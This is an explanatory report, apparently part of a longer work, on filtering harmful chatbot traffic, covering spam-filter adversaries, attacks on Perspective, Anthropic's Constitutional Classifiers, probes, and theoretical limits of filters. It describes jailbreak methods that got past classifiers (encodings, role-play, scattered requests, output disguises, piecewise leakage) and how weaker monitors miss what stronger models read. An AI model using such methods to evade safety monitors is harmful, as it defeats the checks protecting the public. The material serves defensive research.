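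### Spammers who adapt

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains when a spam email gets through but loses something with each change to the email, so it makes changes only when the gain is larger than the loss. A spammer, for example, will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. In the simplest version of the game, the adversary gained 20 points for a delivered email and lost one point for each word it added.

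The researchers played the game with 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. They compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one that made allowance for the adversary:

| What the adversary did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
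| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

For each email that looks innocent, the second filter identifies which spam emails the adversary could have altered to produce it. It then counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. When the adversary added words, this method restored the filter's original performance without blocking any genuine mail.

The result assumes, generously, that each side knows the other's costs and options. Real spammers don't announce what changes they are willing to make. Even in the simulation, the contest did not settle down when the researchers repeated it over many rounds. Words that the adversary used too often became signs of spam, so the adversary dropped them. Once they no longer signaled spam, the adversary used them again.

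Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured the effect of added words on a much larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labelled as spam or genuine. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other used maximum entropy, a method that sets the weights of all the words together so as to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. The table gives the number of innocent words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

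| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose words without testing the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Send a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less unaltered spam than the other filter at the same false positive rate. But a spammer who could test messages against it could fool it far more easily, so a developer who compared the two only on unaltered mail would have chosen the filter that was easier to fool.

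The choice of added words matters a lot. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed several tests of this kind of attack and found mixed results. In one test, the added words made the filter more likely to block genuine mail.

Lowd and Meek found one effective defence, which was to retrain the filters often on recent spam. Before retraining, the added words reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The experiment was preliminary, and in practice the defence requires the email provider to collect new examples faster than spammers find new words.

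### Filters for abusive comments

Publishers wanted something similar for the comments under their articles. In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores a comment for toxicity, which they defined as rudeness likely to make someone leave a discussion. Its developers trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested the API that same month on nine abusive comments from Perspective's website. The comments originally scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity. When the researchers misspelled the insults or put punctuation in them, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. When they added the word "not", so that the comments no longer insulted anyone, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%, with "It's not stupid and wrong"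 scoring 83%.

The nine sentences show that Perspective's scores depended heavily on familiar insults, which explains both kinds of error. Researchers picked and altered the sentences by hand, so the results don't measure how often Perspective failed in use. The training data caused another kind of false positive, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate such mentions with toxicity.

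A year later Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, entered the same misspelled comments again. The comments now scored between 38% and 94%, so Google had evidently made the service more resistant to those misspellings. But a different combination of simple changes brought all nine below 40%, a level that Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven hate-speech detectors from academic papers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most of the hate speech and most of its flags are correct. The same combination of changes lowered the scores of the five detectors that read whole words from between 0.36 and 0.79 to 0.01 or less. The two that read short sequences of letters fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. An altered word is unknown to a word-based detector, but a letter-based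 one can still match parts of it.

Training on altered examples repaired much of the damage from most of the individual changes. Even without an attacker, the six detectors that sorted text into two classes scored only 0.11 to 0.51 on text from new sources, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 on text from the source they were built for. A developer who put a comment filter in front of a chatbot could expect a similar drop, since requests for instructions look unlike insults on social media.

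Perspective kept some of these faults. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that negation still misled it and that the service had not improved significantly since 2017. Gröndahl and colleagues had retested the misspellings but not the negated sentences, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict with this. Google advised against using Perspective for fully automatic moderation because of its errors. The New York Times had planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators, who would lose a few seconds to a wrong score. Google is closing the service, which will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

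### Why email is easier to filter than chat

Spammers can fool a filter with added words, but spam filtering still works, mainly because a filter can make spam unprofitable without stopping every email. Graham estimated in 2002 that it cost about $200 to send a million spam emails, which drew 15 replies at best, or roughly $13 a reply. A filter that stops 95% of the emails raises the cost to about $267 a reply, and few products sold by spam can cover that.

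Someone attacking a chatbot may need only one answer, and can keep trying until a prompt gets past both the filter and the model. Dalvi and colleagues called a single missed spam email relatively insignificant because the recipient just deletes it, but a single chatbot answer with instructions for a biological weapon could do serious harm.

Spam also comes in bulk, so a provider that receives the same advertisement a million times can learn from the first few thousand copies and stop the rest. A jailbreak prompt may arrive only once, in wording that nobody has used before. Bulk mailing also affects how much testing of a filter is worthwhile. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A chatbot user who wants a single answer doesn't need a separate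 round of testing, because any attempt may produce the answer, and the reply usually shows at once whether it worked.

An email contains evidence about its sender besides its wording. Graham's filter also used the headers, which record the servers that handled a message, and he thought spammers would find these harder to disguise than the text. A recipient can also keep a list of trusted senders. Chat companies can investigate or ban users who repeatedly set off the filters, but account history doesn't help them identify misuse by someone who has a new account or has never misused the service before.

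Email recipients don't want spam, and each time they mark a message as spam they give the filter a training example. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the answer and has no reason to report it. Unless another check flags the conversation, the developer may never learn that the filter missed it, and so can't retrain the filter on it. Filters personalized to each user make no sense here either, because the user may be the attacker.

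Spam has to appeal to a human reader, and every disguise weakens the sales pitch, which is why Graham called the message the spammers' "Achilles heel". A jailbreak prompt only has to make sense to the chat model, which can often read text that a simple filter can't, and the prompt can be as long and dull as its author likes.

### Where simple filters are still useful

Exact matching works well when the developer knows what string to look for. A company can check every answer for its own passwords or for numbers in the format of a payment card, and a regular expression will find them faster and more consistently than a language model would. The check would still miss a password that the model had encoded in its answer.

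A filter that compares messages with a list of known jailbreaks will stop users who copy one from a forum or website and paste it unchanged. Other users will reword it, as they did with DAN, but a developer can add each new version to the list in minutes. The list is also easy to inspect, so if it blocks something by mistake, the developer can find and remove the entry responsible.

Simple filters can also select which messages get a check that needs more computation, such as one by [a classifier built from a language model](#). Jain and colleagues suggest treating improbable prompts with another defence instead of rejecting them. One option is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before the chat model reads it. Rewriting tends to break up a nonsense string, but it can make the answers to ordinary prompts worse, so it makes sense to rewrite only the prompts that the perplexity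 filter flags. A user whose prompt is wrongly flagged then gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

This arrangement saves money only if the prompts that pass the first filter skip the second check. With a million harmless prompts a day, the windowed perplexity filter would send about 89,000 to the second check and let 911,000 go straight to the chat model. Most fluent jailbreaks would also skip the second check. A developer worried about those has to run the more capable check on every message and can use perplexity only as an additional warning sign.

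## Classifiers built from language models

A filter has to work out what the user is asking for to recognise a jailbreak written in fluent prose, which word lists and perplexity scores can't do. Developers therefore fine-tune language models to act as filters, as Meta did with Llama Guard. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are unusually well documented. The company has described two generations of them, with figures for the computation they add, the mistakes they make and the time people needed to break them.

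### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should allow and block. The rules cover harmless subjects as well as harmful ones, including harmless subjects that could be mistaken for harmful ones. In Anthropic's example, the constitution allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Claude then writes many prompts and answers for every class of content in the constitution, because real harmful conversations are too rare to supply enough examples. Anthropic translates the synthetic text into other languages and rewrites it in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same forbidden content in many forms.

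This is a direct response to mismatched generalization. Anthropic varies the harmless examples too, so the classifier should not treat an odd format alone as a sign of harm. The method still covers only the languages and styles someone thought to include.

Anthropic adds a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to the training data to reduce false positives. It then fine-tunes language models on all the data to produce classifiers that score text for harm.

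The last step is to set the threshold. For its more recent tests, Anthropic ran each classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and chose the threshold at which the classifier would block 0.1% of them, or the ten highest-scoring conversations out of 10,000. Fixing this rate in advance makes comparisons between classifiers fair.

The output classifier also has to work on unfinished answers, because Claude streams them. Each training example has one label for the whole text, but a harmful answer can begin with several harmless sentences. One training method that Anthropic proposed in 2025 uses the highest score the classifier has given so far:

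prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The number ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, the classifier can give the harmless opening a low score with little penalty, as long as its score rises when the harm appears. This matches how the filter is used, where a single score above the threshold stops the answer.

### The tests of 2025

The best-known results for the first generation come from two different versions of it.

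Anthropic tested the prototype, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found one. But the prototype needed a lot of computing power. It also blocked many harmless questions, and a filter that blocks so much is harder to get past.

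The reworked classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic attacks. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers (about 19 conversations), a difference that was not statistically significant.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a public demonstration by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because it needed changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The most successful strategies included encodings, role-play and replacing dangerous words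 with harmless ones.

According to the 2025 account, the universal jailbreak came from the public demonstration. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes it to a bug bounty programme, which could suggest that it came from the test with 183 participants, but the demonstration also paid prizes.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack, although participants had only a week. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have updated them.

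### Why separate checks on the prompt and the answer failed

In further tests of the first-generation classifiers, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that worked. Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text and rely on the model to reassemble them. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer, for example by using metaphors or replacing dangerous words with innocent ones.

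Some jailbreaks exploit the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. If the prompt sets up a code and the answer uses it, each may look harmless alone. For example, an answer about chemicals can look like a cooking recipe to a classifier that has no access to the code. Other disguises, such as standard text encodings, don't depend on this separation, because a classifier can learn to decode them without the prompt.

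Such attacks also make the model less capable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. A model that does little better than guessing is little help in making a weapon, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find other attacks that weaken the model less.

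### Reading the prompt and answer together

An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input filter would. While the chat model writes, the classifier scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens and can stop the answer. The computer stores the classifier's intermediate results for the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the prompt each time.

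Anthropic's input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked on whole exchanges without special training for that task. Using it this way cost about 50% more than the previous pair of classifiers, because the old output classifier had used an even smaller model.

Anthropic compared the two systems by paying red-teamers to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models drew up lists of key points from the answers of a model without safeguards, then graded the two systems' answers against those lists. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew passing answers to at least six of the eight questions.

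That definition would exclude an attack that got fully detailed answers to five questions, so a low number of vulnerabilities does not mean that the red-teamers obtained nothing harmful.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by a little over half. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack got all eight answers past the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

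These counts are small. If the two systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic thinks this made little difference. The better reason to prefer an exchange classifier is that it has the information the separate classifiers lacked.

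### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all conversations are harmless, and many are obviously so. Running a capable classifier on every one of them wastes most of its work. In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate and expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the expensive check, and r is the share of exchanges that receive both.

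In Anthropic's cascade, the smaller classifier was about a third the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic to it. If compute is proportional to size, the cascade uses on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering, because the updated larger classifier would have used a third as much compute as the old one even without a cascade.

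The first classifier, which uses less compute than the second, can have many false positives, since a mistaken flag only takes some extra compute and the user never notices it. But it must miss very few attacks, because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own red-teaming data.

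In 569,000 queries, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No single attack drew answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Anthropic discloses in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

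A bounty programme measures what participants can do in the time they are willing to spend for the money on offer. The maximum on offer was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the test. Even if nobody wins the top prize, a better-equipped attacker may still succeed.

### Using the model's own activations

The lightweight classifier accounts for 0.33 of the cascade's 0.43 in compute, or about 77%, because it reads everything. Anthropic's next version replaced it with a linear probe, which uses activations the chat model already computes when writing its answer.

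For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

z = w · a + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the probability that the exchange is harmful. The raw score z is called a logit. For example, if the activations are (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −1) and b = −1, then z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is about 73%.

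In practice, the probe uses activations from every layer of the model, but it still needs very little computation compared with a language model. Anthropic calculates that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

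A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, and one mistake is enough to stop a harmless answer. Anthropic therefore trains it on the average logit over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token in a window of 16 has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of about 20%. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. In use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 worked less well.

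The probe faces the same problem with labels as the output classifier. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the opening is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its estimate towards 50%. Anthropic avoids this by weighting the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, differently at each position t:

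wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

total loss = Σ wₜ × lossₜ

The sum in the first line runs over all positions s in the exchange. The loss at each position is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. The parameter τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest-scoring positions.

For a worked case, take three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3, so that the probe becomes suspicious only at the end. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995:

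| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe behaved correctly and the weighted loss is close to zero, whereas equal weights would penalize the probe for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the late alarm was a false positive, and the weighted loss penalizes it about three times as heavily as equal weights would.

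Anthropic tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers had written to obtain harmful information. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, fewer than with the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as few as with its high-compute one. The success rate was higher when Anthropic left out the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. Since Anthropic had collected the attacks beforehand, nobody had adapted them to the probe.

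Averaging the logits of the probe and a separate classifier worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, so an attack that got past one was less likely to get past the other. Anthropic chose the best weights for the average using the same attacks it measured the result on, so the result is somewhat inflated, but equal weights did almost as well.

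Anthropic also says in its announcement that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal representations than its final answer. This is plausible for role-play, but less so for requests disguised as programming tasks. In the experiments in *HARC*, that disguise weakened the harmfulness signal in the model's activations, and a probe can detect harm only if the activations represent it.

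### The production system and its costs

The version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Constitutional Classifiers++, combines all of these parts. The probe scores every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score for those exchanges is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, the result is 0.65. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the result is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderate sign of harm from the probe.

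Anthropic compares the four systems it tested as follows. The cost column sets the first-generation design at 100:

| System | Cost of the classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
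| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost of the final system, 3.5% in the paper, seems to conflict with the announcement, which gives an overhead of roughly 1%. They are percentages of different things. The 3.5% is a share of what the first-generation classifiers cost, and the 1% is a share of what it costs to run Claude. The first generation added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, so

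0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

which is close to the announced figure. The match is only approximate, because the paper measured a new implementation of the first-generation design and the announcement refers to traffic on a particular model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper chat model.

The announcement describes an 87% drop in refusals from the original classifiers, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the drop is only about a third compared with the new implementation of the original design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade. Anthropic measured the final system's rate over a month in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers.

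The figure for vulnerabilities is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, which took 30 hours to find. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system without finding a universal jailbreak. At the old rate, three or four attempts would have succeeded, so this result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a difference that large in their favour would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

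Anthropic also changed the test between systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave the red-teamers sample questions with the grading lists. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the lower rates. But larger rewards for attacks that answered every question may have discouraged people from reporting partial ones.

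According to the paper, Anthropic found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier cannot screen traffic that a configuration error routes around it.

### Why most flags are false

Few users would notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one refusal in 2,000 exchanges, but it looks worse to the people who have to decide what to do about each flag.

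Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The second number is invented. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system flags

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 exchanges

Even if the system catches every harmful exchange, only 100 of the 5,000 flags (2%) are correct. The other 4,900 are on harmless exchanges.

Catching more attacks would hardly change this. A system that caught 90 of the 100 would be right in 1.8% of its flags instead of 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only 100 exchanges, about one in 100,000. It would need fifty times fewer false positives with no loss of detection. The proportion of correct flags depends heavily on how common harm is. With 1,000 harmful exchanges in the 10 million, up to 20% of the flags would be correct.

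The probe's first check shows the same effect on a larger scale. It would send 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges to the second classifier, and at most one in 5,500 of those would be harmful. Refusing them all would be absurd, but checking them again takes little compute.

A company can withhold 5,000 flagged answers automatically, but banning 5,000 users would be unfair when at least 98% of them had done nothing wrong. Reviewing every flag by hand would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If false flags were random, someone with 20 harmless exchanges would have about a 1% chance of receiving one flag, and only about a 0.005% chance of receiving two or more. In practice, some harmless users are flagged much more often than others. A microbiologist, for example, may ask borderline questions every day and receive many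 false flags.

### Topic filters and open-weight classifiers

The two biology monitors that OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent also form a cascade, but the first, which uses less compute, has an easier task than Anthropic's first check. The GPT-5 system card, as Anthropic quotes it, describes it as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content concerns biology. Anthropic's first check looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

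Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm. A small model can detect that a conversation is about viruses without having to identify which facts about viruses are dangerous or infer what the user intends. The more compute-intensive check must then read every conversation about biology, including harmless ones such as homework questions, so r in the cost formula is at least the share of traffic that concerns biology. Filtering by topic therefore works well for a service that gets few biology questions, but badly for one that sells to laboratories.

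The approach is also less suitable for computer crime. Much of the traffic to a coding assistant concerns software, so a topic filter for software would pass nearly everything on to the more capable model. An attacker who can hide the subject of the conversation from the filter does not need to hide the harmful intent from the more capable model, because that model never receives the exchange.

Companies that don't want to build their own classifier can download one, such as Llama Guard. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight reasoning models. Like Llama Guard, they read a policy the developer supplies, but they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A developer can read the reasoning to see why the model flagged something and then reword the policy.

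Both are more flexible than Constitutional Classifiers, whose rules shape the training data, so changing the rules means generating new examples and retraining. But Constitutional Classifiers can learn from thousands of borderline cases that no written policy would spell out, and a small model can apply what it has learned without processing a long document or writing out its reasoning. This saves a lot of computation because the filter has to read every exchange.

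Open weights help attackers as well as developers. Someone with a copy of the filter can test prompts against it on their own computer, as often as they like, without alerting the service they intend to attack. This testing is less useful, though probably still of some use, if the service fine-tunes its own copy or keeps its policy and threshold secret.

Only whoever runs the chat model can use a probe. A company that builds a product on GPT or Claude through the developer's API receives text and can't read the activations, so it has to rely on the developer's probe or add a separate classifier. A company that runs an open-weight chat model itself can train a probe, which would cost almost nothing to run.

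### The filters on the models of late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them, like the first versions, as the same underlying model. Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards. If the underlying model is the same, Fable's extra protection must come from outside it, probably from classifiers, which Anthropic used for Fable 5.

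Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the classifiers on Fable 5 since its release in June. It relaunched the model around the beginning of July, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. The new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure covers a single known technique, the easiest kind of attack to train against. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

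In biology, the complaints were about false positives, which switched users to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests, with the clearest benefit for everyday questions about health and education. Switching models makes sense when most flags are false, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. But it is safe only if the weaker model can't help much with harmful questions.

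OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has separate classifiers for biology as well as trained refusals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

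SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a rare test of a model with and without its classifiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received versions of the model with different safeguards before the release. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a test about evading screening, though a comparable version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused them. With the full safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every time, so the classifiers were probably responsible for nearly all the refusals.

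SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI also acknowledged that resistance to jailbreaks had regressed during development and that it had adjusted when its models refuse high-risk requests. The filter had compensated for a fault in the refusal training, as a second layer should, but this also meant that anyone who tested only the complete system could not see the fault.

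## What no filter weaker than the model can catch

A filter has to read every message, so developers usually build it from a much smaller model than the one it guards. Anthropic, for example, built its classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker may be able to disguise a request so that only the larger model understands it. Several researchers have tried to prove that filters will always have weaknesses of this kind. How much their theorems matter for a working filter depends on the assumptions, some of which are far from practice.

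### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded from their 2023 experiments that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it guards, a principle they call safety-capability parity. If a model can read an encoding that its filter can't, a user can send a request in that encoding and ask for the answer in it too, and the filter can't decode either one.

In those experiments, GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. A filter built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and placed in front of GPT-4 would therefore have had little chance of recognising those requests as harmful.

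Blocking whatever the filter can't read would stop crude encodings, but it would also stop harmless users who send unusual file formats or write in rare languages. It would not catch disguised text that looks ordinary. Wei and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn to hide messages inside innocent-looking text, and that even skilled human reviewers may struggle with such text unless they have help.

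A filter needs to match the chat model in understanding more than in size. A small filter that has learned a particular code can recognise it as well as a large one. But each new chat model may understand things its predecessor didn't, so a developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old filter can end up with a model that understands prompts the filter doesn't.

Exchange classifiers narrow the gap by reading the model's reply along with the prompt. Anthropic found that requests scattered in pieces through a long prompt often became detectable once the model began to answer. The model tended to put the pieces back together in ways that resembled codes the classifier had already learned to block, so the classifier didn't have to reassemble the request on its own.

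Probes further reduce what a weaker filter misses, because they read the chat model's own activations. If the model decodes a request, the decoded meaning may appear there, and a probe can detect it without doing any decoding itself. Even a tiny probe can therefore benefit from nearly everything the model understands. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes often detect a problem earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

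A filter that reads the model's activations can't detect harm that they don't represent. Understanding a request also isn't enough to judge it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that the boundary between legitimate defence and forbidden attack is often very fine in cybersecurity. The paper reports better accuracy from replacing the usual linear probe with a small network that processes the activations in sequence.

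### Why no filter can judge every program

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that even a very capable filter can't be perfect. They distinguished rules about the text itself, such as a list of forbidden words, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for a crime. A program can always check the first kind, but most filters built from language models try to enforce the second.

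Their first argument concerns computer programs. Chat models can write them, and a developer may want to block the harmful ones. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files. Suppose one could. For any program Q that leaves the files alone, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

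Problems of this kind are called undecidable, which means that no method gives the right answer in every case, but most cases may still be easy. A filter can also block any program whose behaviour it can't establish, though it will then block some harmless ones.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. But that example also counts against their pessimism, since antivirus software catches enough malware that companies keep using it even though it misses some.

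Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user gives it, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text, such as a cake recipe, and any forbidden one, some reversible rule swaps the two. If the model is following that rule, the cake recipe in its answer is the forbidden text in code. A filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the rule can't exclude this, so it has to forbid the recipe. The same applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing.

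The logic is valid, but the user normally has to tell the model which rule to follow, and an exchange classifier reads that message too. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their result does not cover filters that consider both prompt and answer, and they did not examine methods that use a model's internal representations. The example would also be hard to use in practice, because a rule that turns one particular cake recipe into one particular forbidden text has to contain that text in some form, and a user who could write the rule would hardly need the answer. A general-purpose code works on answers the user doesn't know yet, but its output usually looks encoded.

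### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues write the forbidden text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, … eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins them. Many malicious programs consist of functions that are each quite ordinary. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never sees the others, and it doesn't know S. Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his robot stories, where several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person.

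This argument applies to filters of any strength, including one as capable as the model. How much it matters in practice depends on what the user already knows. At one extreme, a user could get a chatbot to spell out any text one letter at a time, but only by already knowing which letters to ask for. A more realistic worry is a user who knows the overall design of something dangerous and lacks one technical step.

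Glukhov and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, a filter that permits only two different answers can still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 conversations. Nobody could do this by hand, and a company that monitors its accounts would have many chances to notice.

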